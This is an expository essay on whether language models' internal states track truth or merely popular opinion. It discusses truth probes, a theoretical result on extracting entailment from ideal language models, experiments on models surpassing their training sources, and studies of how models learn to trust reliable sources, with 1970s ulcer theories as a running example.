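Coherence means that the state at least roughly respects logic and probability. The model should not give a high probability to both "Stress causes ulcers" and "Stress does not cause ulcers", and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its probability. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a state that tracks what most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as one that tracks truth, so coherence alone cannot identify a belief. They make the same point about accuracy, because on any set of questions that researchers can mark with confidence, the true answers are likely to be the widely accepted ones.

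Coherence can sometimes distinguish representing that something is so from representing that people say so, on questions about which people have no opinion. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either odd or even, so a coherent system's probabilities for "odd" and "even" should add up to 1. Hardly anyone believes either claim, so a state that measured how widely people accept a claim would be near 0 for both. Divided opinion can also be incoherent. If 60% of people accept one claim and 60% accept another, as few as 20% may accept both, so most people can accept each claim while most reject the combination. But if 99% accept each, at least 98% accept both, so near-unanimous opinion looks almost as coherent as truth.

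A uniform state represents truth in the same way across subjects, so a method for reading it that works for claims about cities also works for claims about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity mainly for practical reasons, since it would let researchers discover what a model believes about questions whose answers the researchers do not know.

The standard of use is more helpful for distinguishing a state that represents a claim from one that represents people making that claim. It requires the model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief when it decides what to write. In one of their examples, a user is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model that represents umbrellas as keeping people dry will recommend the umbrella. If researchers alter its activations so that it represents this as false, and it then recommends the newspaper,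 it was probably using the state as a belief. A state that represented only what people say about umbrellas would help predict conversations about the weather, but it would not by itself give the model a reason to recommend an umbrella.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubted that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs in a model, partly because one cannot really pay a model for winning a bet. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found more order in the behaviour of capable models than this doubt might suggest. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then tested whether a single number for each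 case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict outputs they had held back.

Some of the prompts should lead to the same decision if the model has one consistent belief. Suppose a bet pays £2 if a patient has kidney disease and loses £1 if not. If *z* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 2*z* > 1 − *z*, or when *z* is above one third. An instruction to act whenever the probability exceeds one third should therefore produce the same choices, as should an instruction to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. For the most capable models, one number inferred for each case ranked the held-back outputs correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two numbers per case brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable.

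This is good evidence by the standard of use. The bets were on whether the patient had the disease, not on what a doctor would say, so the number worked like a belief about the patient. It could have worked the same way even if the model had learned about kidney disease only from doctors who were wrong.

### False beliefs and how they change

A false belief can play the same part in a person's thinking as a true one. The patient who blamed stress for his ulcer might have changed jobs because of that belief, just as he would have if it had been true. Herrmann and Levinstein begin with true beliefs only because these give researchers something to test against, and they hope to use the same methods to find systematically false ones. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that researchers can implant false claims in a model by further training. It found that the model's internal representations of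 those claims then resemble those of known truths more than known falsehoods, and that the model comes to represent the original truth as false.

We therefore cannot decide whether a state is a belief by asking whether it is always correct. It is more useful to ask what would change the state and what the system does with it. For example, three people in 1982 might hold different states about ulcers. A stomach specialist thinks that stress causes them, a pollster has recorded that most specialists think so, and a patient has taken the specialist's word for it. All three read that researchers have found bacteria in almost every patient with an ulcer. The specialist may begin to change her mind. The pollster leaves his record alone because the specialists have not changed their minds yet, and the patient waits to hear what the specialist says. By the mid-1990s, most specialists blame bacteria.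 The pollster updates his record, and the patient stops blaming stress and asks for antibiotics.

The patient's and the pollster's states changed together because both followed the specialists. But the patient used his state to decide how to treat his ulcer, so it was a belief about ulcers, while the pollster's was a record of opinion that he used to describe specialists. A state can therefore represent that something is so even if it changes only when other people change their minds. Epistemic deference often produces such beliefs, and a language model might have them too. Such a model would believe that stress causes ulcers, as the patient did, without tracking whether it does.

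Models can also use the same state to represent either that something is so or that people say so. A model helping a user write a play set in 1975 needs to know what doctors thought about the stomach then, but should not rely on those views if the user asks about his own stomach. These uses may not be fully separate inside a model, since *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that adopting a persona partly shifts a model's internal representations of what is true.

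### A test with a thousand claims

Suppose researchers have 1,000 claims and know which of them are true. They also know which claims people generally accept. Truth and accepted opinion agree on 920 of the claims, counting both truths that people accept and falsehoods that they reject. On the other 80, people accept a falsehood or reject a truth. The researchers want to know whether a detector, which reads a model's activations and labels each claim true or false, follows truth or opinion. (Truth probes are detectors of this kind.)

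A detector that follows opinion perfectly gets all 920 agreed claims right and all 80 disputed claims wrong, for an overall score of 92%. A detector that follows the truth but makes random errors 5% of the time should get about 874 of the agreed claims and 76 of the disputed ones right, for an overall score of 95%. The table also includes a detector that follows opinion with the same rate of random error.

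| Detector | 920 agreed claims | 80 disputed claims | All 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows opinion, no random error | 920 right (100%) | 0 right (0%) | 920 right (92%) |
| Follows truth, 5% random error | 874 right (95%) | 76 right (95%) | 950 right (95%) |
| Follows opinion, 5% random error | 874 right (95%) | 4 right (5%) | 878 right (87.8%) |

On the agreed claims, a detector that follows opinion does at least as well as the one that follows truth. If their rates of random error are equal, the two are indistinguishable on these claims, so adding more of them to the test would not help tell the detectors apart. The overall scores differ by only a few percentage points. In a random sample of 100 claims, the detector that follows opinion without random error would get about 92 right and the one that follows truth about 95, but chance could easily move either score two or three points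 up or down.

A few disputed claims are enough to tell the detectors apart. A detector that follows the truth with 5% random error would get three disputed claims in a row wrong only about once in 8,000 tries, while one that perfectly follows opinion would get all three wrong every time.

A detector that follows opinion can even get a higher overall score than one that follows truth. If truth and opinion agreed on 960 of the 1,000 claims instead of 920, a perfect follower of opinion would score 96%, while the follower of truth would still score about 95%. A perfect follower of opinion scores higher whenever the share of claims on which truth and opinion agree exceeds the other detector's accuracy. Researchers raise that share when they keep only well-settled claims to be sure of marking them correctly.

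Disputed claims are hard to collect, because someone has to know that accepted opinion about them is wrong. Researchers can find popular misconceptions that experts have corrected, but a detector that only follows expert opinion will get those right too. For example, doctors in 1975 wrongly believed that stress caused ulcers, but medical opinion has changed since then, so a detector that follows today's doctors would correctly label that claim false.

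## What a perfect model of speakers would know

In experiments on language models, the model predicts speakers imperfectly and the detector reads the model imperfectly. We can test the argument from modelling speakers to modelling the world more cleanly with mathematics, by supposing that a model predicts its speakers perfectly and working out what anyone could recover from its predictions.

In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen respond to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of text cannot learn meaning. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen argue that people write to inform one another, and that this affects which sentences come after which. A system that knew exactly how often each sentence comes after each other sentence could therefore recover some facts about meaning,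 namely which sentences entail which. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat".

### Sentences, belief states and averages

The proof treats a sentence as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, a common way of making truth conditions precise. If the only open question is whether John has 0, 1, 2 or 3 cats, there are four possible worlds. "John has at least two cats" is the set of worlds in which he has 2 or 3. A sentence *x* entails a sentence *y* if every world in *x*'s set is also in *y*'s.

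Each speaker has a belief state, the way she takes the world to be. Merrill and colleagues represent it by a single possible world, as if she had an opinion on everything and no doubts. She writes sentences one at a time, each depending on what she believes and what she has already written, until she produces an end mark, which counts as true in every world.

A language model is trained on texts without access to the beliefs of the people who wrote them. Speakers with many different beliefs contribute to its training data, so the probability of a text is an average over belief states. This average is the sum, over all belief states *w*, of the share of speakers who have that belief state, p(w), times the probability that such a speaker writes the text. In the paper's example, a passage about swinging swords long ago gets more of its probability from speakers like a legendary Viking than from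 people reviewing coffee makers on Reddit. An ideal model assigns every text a probability equal to this average.

### Speakers who pick truths at random

The simplest speakers in the paper are "uniformly truthful". Such a speaker picks each sentence at random, with equal chances, from all the sentences that are true in her belief state, including the end mark. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with *x* followed by *y*, and p(xx) the probability that it begins with *x* twice. Theorem 1 states that *x* entails *y* exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), that is, when speakers who have just said *x* are as likely to say *y* next as to repeat *x*.

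The proof takes four steps:

1. If *n* sentences are true in a speaker's belief state, she says each of them with probability 1/*n* and never says any other. She therefore starts with *x* and then *y* with probability 1/*n*² if she believes both, and with probability 0 otherwise.
2. Every belief state in which *x* is true contributes p(w)/*n*² to p(xx). It contributes the same amount to p(xy) if *y* is also true in it, and nothing if *y* is false.
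3. Subtracting p(xy) from p(xx) therefore leaves the contributions of the belief states in which *x* is true and *y* is false.
4. Each of these contributions is greater than zero, because the theorem assumes that every belief state has some speakers. They add up to zero only if there are none of them, which means that *y* is true wherever *x* is. That is what entailment means.

Suppose, for example, that the four beliefs about John's cats are equally common, and that the language has three sentences, "at least one", "at least two" and "at least three", plus the end mark.

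| Number of cats the speaker believes in | What she can say | Chance of each choice | Chance of any given pair of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | end mark | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | "at least one", end mark | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | "at least one", "at least two", end mark | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 3 | all three sentences, end mark | 1/4 | 1/16 |

Let *x* be "at least two" and *y* be "at least one". Only speakers who believe there are two or three cats say *x*, and they also believe *y*. So p(xy) = (1/4)(1/9 + 1/16) = 25/576. Since p(xx) is the same, the test gives the correct result that "at least two" entails "at least one".

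In the other direction, p(yx) is again 25/576, because the same speakers believe both sentences. But speakers who believe there is exactly one cat can also say "at least one" twice, so p(yy) is a quarter of 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16, or 61/576. The two numbers differ, so "at least one" does not entail "at least two". The gap of 36/576, or 1/16, comes entirely from the one-cat speakers, who make up a quarter of all speakers and repeat "at least one" a quarter of the time.

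Merrill and colleagues do not consider these speakers realistic. People try to be informative rather than state truths at random, and it is impossible to choose uniformly among the true sentences of a language with infinitely many sentences.

### Speakers who weigh information against effort

Their second kind of speaker follows ideas from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people try to tell their listeners enough without saying too much. These speakers imagine a listener who is trying to work out which world they have in mind. They are more likely to say a sentence the more it helps that listener and the less effort it takes to say. The probability that a speaker with belief state *w* writes the text *z* is proportional to exp(αI − c), where I is the information *z* gives the listener about *w*, c is the effort, and α measures how much the speaker cares about being informative. A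 sentence that follows from what the speaker has already said gives the listener no information.

If # stands for the end mark, Theorem 2 states that for such speakers *x* entails *y* exactly when

p(xy)/p(x#) = p(yy)/p(y#).

The ratio on the left compares how often speakers continue with *y* after *x* with how often they stop there. The ratio on the right compares how often speakers repeat *y* with how often they stop after saying it once. Repeating *y* takes effort but gives the listener no new information, so the right-hand ratio measures how much effort *y* takes. If *x* entails *y*, saying *y* after *x* also adds no information, so the ratios are equal.

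In the cat example, suppose that the listener starts out thinking 0, 1, 2 and 3 cats equally likely, that α is 1, and that the effort of saying any of the three sentences halves its weight relative to stopping. If a speaker believes there are three cats, "at least three" raises the listener's probability for that number from 1/4 to 1, while "at least one" raises it only to 1/3. She is therefore three times as likely to open with "at least three" as with "at least one". After "at least two", adding "at least one" gives the listener no new information, so speakers add it half as often as they stop. Speakers who have said "at least one" also repeat it half as often as they stop, so the two ratios match. In the other direction, the ratios differ. Speakers who have said "at least one" add "at least two" only about 0.27 times as often as they stop, whereas the ratio for repeating "at least two"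 is still 0.5.

Merrill and colleagues corrected the theorem in an erratum. Entailment guarantees that the two ratios are equal, but they can also be equal when *y* very nearly contradicts *x*. For example, "I'm in a US state" nearly contradicts "I'm not in North America", because only somebody in Hawaii could truthfully say both. The proof of Theorem 1 works because every belief state that affects the sum changes it in the same direction. With informative speakers, states in which *y* is false lower the left-hand ratio, but states in which *y* is true and new to the listener raise it, so the two effects can cancel out.

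A more general theorem in the paper drops the assumptions about how people choose their words. According to this theorem, text probabilities determine a relation such as entailment if and only if any two interpretations of the language that differ on the relation would give some text a different probability. Entailment plausibly meets this condition, since what people's sentences mean surely affects what they say. But the theorem gives no method for recovering the relation.

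### The number of cats John actually has

Neither theorem depends on how many cats John has. The worlds in the formulas are the ones speakers believe in, and p(w) is the share of speakers who hold a belief, not the chance that it is correct. Suppose John has one cat and adopts two more without anyone's beliefs changing. Every speaker is then as likely as before to write any given text, so the averages and the ideal model stay the same. The model still gives probability 25/576 to texts that begin "at least two, at least one", although that opening was false before the adoption and is true now.

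In a footnote about language models that generate false statements, Merrill and colleagues presume that such statements also occur in the training data. They say this fits their assumption of truthful speakers, which requires only that people produce "sentences they believe are true, not sentences that are actually true".

The speakers' accuracy does not affect the test's verdicts. If 97% of them believed John had three cats and 1% believed each of the other numbers, the gap between p(yy) and p(yx) would shrink from 1/16 to 1/400, but not to zero, so the verdicts would stay the same. This would be true whether John had three cats or none. A model of a badly mistaken community can therefore recover entailments as well as a model of a well-informed one. For example, an ideal model of doctors in 1975 could recover that "Stress causes most ulcers" entails "Stress causes some ulcers".

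A perfect model would also contain information about how many speakers hold each belief. Suppose only speakers who believe there are three cats ever say "at least three", and they open with it a quarter of the time. If one text in sixteen opens that way, a quarter of all speakers must believe there are three cats. Someone who knew how these speakers choose their sentences could work out the share holding each of the other beliefs in the same way. A perfect model of speakers would therefore contain information about how their sentences' truth conditions are related and what they believe. But two communities with the same beliefs would yield the same model even if one was right and the other wrong, so the model would not contain the sentences' truth values.

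If all speakers share an opinion, the test can get even the relations between truth conditions wrong. Suppose nobody believes that John has exactly one cat, perhaps because everyone thinks cats never live without other cats, and that the other three beliefs are equally common. Then p(yx) and p(yy) are both 25/432, so by the test "at least one" entails "at least two". The theorem rules this out by assuming that every belief state has some speakers. One dissenter would be enough for an ideal model to avoid the error, but if everyone writing about ulcers in 1975 had blamed stress, then by the test every other sentence would have entailed "Stress is the main cause of ulcers". Every sentence also entails a logical truth, so the test could not have distinguished the doctors' mistake from one.

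The result also leaves reference open because, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye object, writers who meant something different could have produced text with the same statistics. Merrill and colleagues say that an ideal model encodes meaning "in this inferentialist sense", in which knowing what a sentence means is knowing what follows from it. Someone who thinks a model's "cat" refers to cats still needs one of the accounts of inherited reference to explain why.

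### From the world to beliefs to text

The theorems take people's beliefs as given, but beliefs usually depend on the world. John's neighbours believe he has two cats because they have seen two cats on his windowsill. If he had three, some of them would probably have noticed and written something different. The world can therefore affect an ideal model through people's beliefs.

Information theory has a standard result about such chains, the data-processing inequality. Merrill and colleagues do not use it, but it applies naturally to their set-up. Let W be the state of the world, B the beliefs of all the speakers taken together, and T the text they produce. The mutual information I(W;T) is the average amount, in bits, by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about the world. If text depends on the world only through beliefs, then

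I(W;T) ≤ I(W;B).

The text carries no more information about the world than the speakers' beliefs jointly do, because those beliefs are its only connection to the world. Someone who knew all the beliefs would learn nothing more about the world by reading the text, so she would already know at least as much about it as someone who had only read the text. For the same reason, a model trained on the text cannot carry more information about the world than the text does.

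For example, suppose John is equally likely to have one cat or two, which is one bit of uncertainty. His neighbour's belief about the number is right nine times out of ten, whichever it is, so her belief carries about 0.53 bits about the cats. If she always writes down what she believes, her text also carries 0.53 bits. If she writes the other number by mistake one time in ten, her text is wrong 18% of the time and carries only about 0.32 bits. A reader who has only this text cannot recover the lost information.

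The inequality depends on several assumptions. "Beliefs" must include everything in people's minds that affects what they write, such as half-remembered observations and degrees of confidence. The world must affect the text only through those beliefs, which isn't strictly true, since an instrument can log its own readings and a fatal illness changes who is left to write. The text must be the model's only source, so the model can't have a camera or a search engine. If people also rate its answers during training, their beliefs have to count as part of B. The inequality concerns information relative to some starting set of probabilities for the possible worlds, so it does not cover knowledge that designers build in.

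The inequality concerns people's beliefs jointly, so it allows a reader to learn more than any one person knows. If doctors in 1975 would have blamed stress whatever the real cause was, their statements blaming stress carried no information about the cause, however often they repeated them. But their reports of relapses did carry some information, so a reader of everything they wrote might have suspected an infection even if no doctor did. Pooling what many people say can also make a reader more accurate than any of them.

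The inequality also does not limit what a system can deduce. Logical and mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so discovering one does not reduce uncertainty about which world is actual and counts as zero bits of information. For example, a system that had read only the few pages that contain the rules of chess could in principle discover who wins a certain endgame, even if no player had ever known, without gaining information in this sense.

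However, an ideal predictor's continuations of a text would not include its discovery. Its probabilities match the speakers' by definition, so if players misjudge the endgame, it will give a high probability to the same misjudgement. An ideal model of the doctors of 1975 would still produce text attributing ulcers to stress, whatever a careful reader could work out from its probabilities.

### The entailment test on real language models

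The theorems require exact probabilities, which are hard to get from real text. Merrill and colleagues estimated that applying their test by counting would take about 10 billion sentences if each were four words long, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3. Each further word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so sentences of ten words would take around 10¹⁷ sentences, or ten million times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. A language model can estimate probabilities for sentences that are not in its training text, but the test for informative speakers also needs the probability of a sentence followed by itself. People rarely repeat a sentence this way, so training does little to make a model's estimates of these probabilities accurate.

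The test did work on an artificial language with three possible worlds and seven utterances, each true in a different selection of the worlds. A program simulated the informative speakers and wrote up to 10 million texts. Two simple models learned from these, one that counted whole texts and one that predicted each utterance from the two before it. Across about 1.1 million pairs of texts, the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios in Theorem 2 was on average much closer to zero when the first text entailed the second. The predicting model needed less data than the counting model. The "worlds" were only numbers, so there were no facts for the models to be right or wrong about.

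Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on 12 real language models, the smallest and largest from each of six families, ranging from GPT-2 with 117 million weights to Llama 2 with 70 billion. They used four broad collections of sentence pairs built with the help of crowd workers, the largest containing 392,702 pairs, and generated five smaller sets from templates. One template set pairs "At least two of the crops failed" with "At least one of the crops failed", which follows from it, and with "At least three of the crops failed", which does not. The labels record whether one sentence follows from the other, so a model can do well on them without knowing whether any crops failed.

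For each pair, the researchers computed a score from the model's probabilities:

log p(xy) − log p(x#) − log p(yy) + log p(y#).

This is Theorem 2 rewritten with logarithms, so the score should be about zero when *x* entails *y*. They expected other pairs to score higher because speakers avoid saying what they have already implied. They measured success by how often a randomly chosen entailed pair scored lower than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing would give 50%.

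The score separated the pairs in the opposite direction, with entailed pairs tending to score higher than the others on all four broad collections. With its sign reversed, the score did better than chance and a baseline that used only the length of one of the sentences, though it was far from perfect. Models that were better at predicting text also did better on the reversed test. In a model called Pythia, performance on three of the collections rose sharply together after about a billion tokens of training. Removing contradictory pairs, which one would expect to score low, did not change the direction. Fitting the weights of the four terms with a simple statistical model also gave mostly reversed signs. Among the template sets, sentences with "and" and "or" followed the original direction, as did most of those about numbers, while the other three followed the reversed one.

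Merrill and colleagues suspected that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. They took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news and reviews, and checked how often the sixth followed from the first five. It did in 0.24% to 1.88% of cases, depending on the source. They estimated that speakers who avoided redundancy would write such a sentence at most about once in 22,000, which they round to one in 100,000. About 44% of the redundant sentences were repetitions, as when a diner complaining about a beer insists that the fruit in it was a lemon and not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, as when a reviewer describes watery oysters for several sentences and then says they were disappointing.

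Repetition does not seem to explain the reversal. If the reversal arose because writers repeat themselves in case readers miss something, repeating the first sentence several times before applying the test should restore the original direction. The researchers tried this, and the score still worked only in reverse. The reversed score improved somewhat, but adding blank spaces instead of repetitions produced most of the same improvement, perhaps because the extra tokens gave the models more steps of computation. The researchers think a more promising cause is the way people explain things. A good explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in, so people may be especially likely to state a conclusion just after giving the grounds for it.

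The reversed direction is also less surprising than it looks. Theorem 2 gives the score for entailed pairs but doesn't determine whether other pairs should score higher or lower. With the uniformly truthful speakers of Theorem 1, other pairs would always score below zero, which is the direction the researchers found on the broad collections. In the cats example, "at least one" followed by "at least two" scores about −0.9 with those speakers and about −0.6 with the informative ones, compared with 0 for the reverse order. But real speakers are not uniformly truthful, and uniform truthfulness would not explain why most of the pairs about numbers went the other way. The models' probability estimates may also have been systematically wrong, which Merrill and colleagues acknowledge could produce the reversal whatever the speakers were like.

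## How a model can become more accurate than its sources

If 60% of speakers would answer a question correctly, an ideal model of them puts 60% of its probability on the correct answer. Answers drawn from the model in proportion to its probabilities will then be right 60% of the time, whatever their words refer to. Some other ways of choosing answers, or of training the model to do more than predict speakers, can make it more accurate than any person it learned from.

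### Pooling what many people say

The simplest method is to take the most common answer. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, compared with about 75% for a group of 11. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785. Taking the majority answer works because, when people's mistakes are independent, 51 or more of the 101 are unlikely to be wrong about the same question.

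Now suppose that on one question in ten, everybody has learned the same false answer from the same textbook. On the other nine, they answer independently and are each right two thirds of the time. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 90% of the time, and adding more people cannot raise its accuracy above 90%. Unanimity is also no sign of accuracy here, since people are unanimous only on the questions they all get wrong.

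*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of pooling to models that learn by imitation. Its theory depends on temperature, a setting that controls how a model samples answers. At a temperature of 1, the model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most probable answer, and near zero the model almost always gives it. With the usual formula, a 60% to 40% split between two answers becomes about 84% to 16% at a temperature of 0.25.

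Their first theorem is that if all the experts face the same questions and contribute equally, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot do better than the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. The second is that the imitator can beat every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would beat them by always giving its most probable answer, so a low temperature works like a majority vote.

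This can help even when the experts are wrong most of the time. Suppose three people each know one subject perfectly and guess among ten possible answers on the other two. If the subjects come up equally often, each person is right 40% of the time. On any question, the person who knows the subject contributes a third of the probability to the right answer, and the other two people's guesses raise the total to 40%. Each wrong answer gets about 7%, so a model that always gives the most probable answer will be right every time.

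Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, using models with 50 million weights. They trained the models on written records of games on the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or the board. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data.

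Most of the improvement came from a few positions. The researchers suggest that weak players often play reasonably until one serious blunder, and that different players make different blunders. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, probably because their moves were less varied. The researchers write that a 1000-rated player may be like "a noisy 1500 rated player", but that a 1500-rated player is not a noisy version of someone rated 2000. If most weak players fell into the same trap, the model's most probable move would fall into it too. Zhang and colleagues therefore say their results are evidence that a model can remove errors, but not that it can find solutions beyond human experts.

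Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, treat pooling as one of three ways a model can surpass the sources it imitates. A model may also benefit when specialists write mostly about what they know, or when it combines facts that no single person knew together. To study all three, the researchers simulated experts who wrote with varying accuracy about a world of fictional people, places and relationships. In the pooling experiment, each expert knew 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. A model trained on text from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answers. When it sampled answers at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

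Doctors' false beliefs about ulcers in 1975 were systematic. If 90% of their writing on the cause of ulcers blamed stress, a model trained on it would output "stress" 90% of the time at temperature 1 and nearly always at a temperature close to zero. Pooling would make the model less accurate by removing the few dissenting answers that might have been right.

### Whether training favours consistent answers

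Training might also favour truth because true statements fit together. One rule of arithmetic covers millions of correct sums, while careless mistakes follow no rule, so a model would have to memorise each one. A model with limited capacity might therefore learn the truth more readily than the mistakes, even if both were equally common in its training text.

Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematics. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version, the errors were random, so a calculation that should have ended in 2*x* + 15 might end in 2*x* + 11. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*.

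Krestnikov added up the probabilities the model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error-generating program could have produced, then calculated the correct solution's share of that total. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. The table also includes an older measure, the percentage of problems on which the model gave the correct solution a higher probability than the particular wrong one in its training text.

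| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule | Head-to-head wins, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

Only the largest of these models favoured the correct solutions over random errors. Small models also give some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training, so the low scores of the smaller ones do not show a preference for falsehood. When Krestnikov trained the smallest size on a related set of problems with only correct solutions, its share was 64.1% instead of the ideal 100%. The result on a second set of problems was similar, at 59.4% for 86 million parameters.

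No model in the table favoured the truth over a systematic false rule. Their scores fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to assign more probability to shorter text. Among solutions of equal length, scores ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%. Larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, also scored close to 50%. In a test with ordinary text, half the Wikipedia paragraphs in a training set had every "France" replaced with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo", and the models again showed no preference for the originals.

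The first version of the paper offered a more ambitious explanation, that models favor truth because it is easier to compress, meaning it can be described more briefly. The main evidence came from an experiment that varied the number of false rules. With one false rule, the smallest models favored the correct answer in 47% of head-to-head comparisons. With two false rules, one chosen at random for each problem, they favored it in 79%. This seemed to show that models favor the correct answer more when they need extra information to track which false rule applies.

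Krestnikov has since withdrawn this evidence, because the comparison favours the correct answer even if a model only copies frequencies. With two false rules, such a model assigns 50% probability to the correct answer and 25% to each false one, so the correct answer wins both comparisons even though half the probability is on falsehoods. When Krestnikov added up all the false answers, the correct share was 47.9% with one false rule and 47.8% with two. In a second experiment, which used a single false rule that needed a table of between 1 and 64 numbers, making the table longer did not increase the correct share either. The experiments therefore have not demonstrated the role of compression, which remains a motivation for the work.

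Predictability seems to matter more. In another experiment, a digit visible in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared with it. Models with 418 million parameters or more could learn this pattern, and their correct share fell to about 43% to 45%, from 54% to 57% when the wrong answer was chosen at random. They still gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong answer in the training text, so the drop may reflect lower confidence in the correct answer rather than a preference for the wrong one.

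The finding about systematic errors had one exception. Models of every size favored the truth over a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a calculation, and the correct share was 55.6% for the largest model. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Models also seemed to do better when other calculations checked the results of a false rule, but only on the head-to-head measure that had proved misleading elsewhere.

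The accepted view of ulcers in 1975 was closer to the systematic rule than to the random errors, because different doctors gave the same explanation and it fit most of what they wrote.

### Learning which sources to trust

If a newspaper has been right about matters a careful reader could check, she gives more weight to its claims about matters she cannot. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) found that language models can learn to do something similar.

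Researchers gave famous people made-up names and trained a model on questions and answers about them. For example, if "xyz" stood for Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" would be "queen". The training data also included statements of who each name stood for, each beginning with one of two random strings of letters. Statements that began with one string always agreed with the questions and answers, and statements that began with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new names, this time without any questions and answers. Tests on the new names showed that the model had learned more from statements that began with the string that had marked accurate statements.

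The effect was small, and on one test the model learned more from statements that began with a string it had never seen than from those that began with the reliable string. It may therefore have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one. In another version, the usually reliable string was occasionally wrong, and the model made the same kind of mistake as people who trust a good newspaper. When that string was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed the false statements that followed it more than the true statements that followed the other string, even though its training included questions and answers that contradicted the false ones.

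In this experiment, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text. A 1975 medical textbook would easily have passed that test, since it agreed with the journals, lectures and patients. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings might seem consistent enough for a model to absorb them.

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models group sources by features that truthful writers tend to share, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They call such a group's common character a persona. A model that has learned a truthful persona could use it on subjects where it has no direct evidence about who is right.

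To test this, they fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chatbot-style model, on true answers to questions that people often get wrong. They then asked it unrelated questions from the same collection. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% afterwards. The researchers' own ratings rose from 32% to 58%. Training on ordinary trivia did not help, so the improvement did not come merely from practice at answering questions. But some of it may have come from the collection itself, because many of the questions assume something false, so "no" is often a good answer.

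They also trained small models on arithmetic written by simulated speakers who disagreed about what various symbols meant. For each symbol, one meaning counted as true and another as false. The model could predict that a new speaker who was truthful about three symbols would also be truthful about a fourth if some speakers in the training data were truthful about all the symbols. It could not do this reliably if every speaker was truthful about only some of them, even though it had seen the true meaning of every symbol.

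Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with what most experts in a field agree on. The definition is sensible for separating vaccine research from conspiracy websites, but in 1975 a model that perfectly identified truthful sources by this definition would still have repeated the experts' mistaken view of what causes ulcers.

Abreu and colleagues have since shown that a model can also benefit from specialists without identifying them as reliable, as long as the specialists write more about their own subjects. Suppose a lawyer correctly answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of questions about codes, a cryptographer does the reverse, and the two kinds of question are equally common. Each is right 60% of the time overall. If both write equally often about both subjects, a model that copies them at temperature 1 will also be right 60% of the time. But if each writes 80%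 of the text on their own subject, the model will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem about perfect imitators, which assumed that the experts contribute equally to every question.

In their simulated world, this worked even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. With enough experts who kept closely to their own subjects, the model came close to perfect accuracy. Abreu and colleagues present this as a way to overcome misconceptions that non-specialists share. But their simulation seems to have generated each expert's errors separately, so it did not include a misconception that everyone shared. In any case, the stomach specialists of 1975 were themselves wrong about ulcers, and they wrote most of the specialist literature on the subject.

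### Combining facts and drawing conclusions

A truth that nobody has stated can follow from things that different people have written. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical articles linked Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers turn cold and white, to unusually thick blood. Other articles reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, and a later clinical trial found that it helped some patients.

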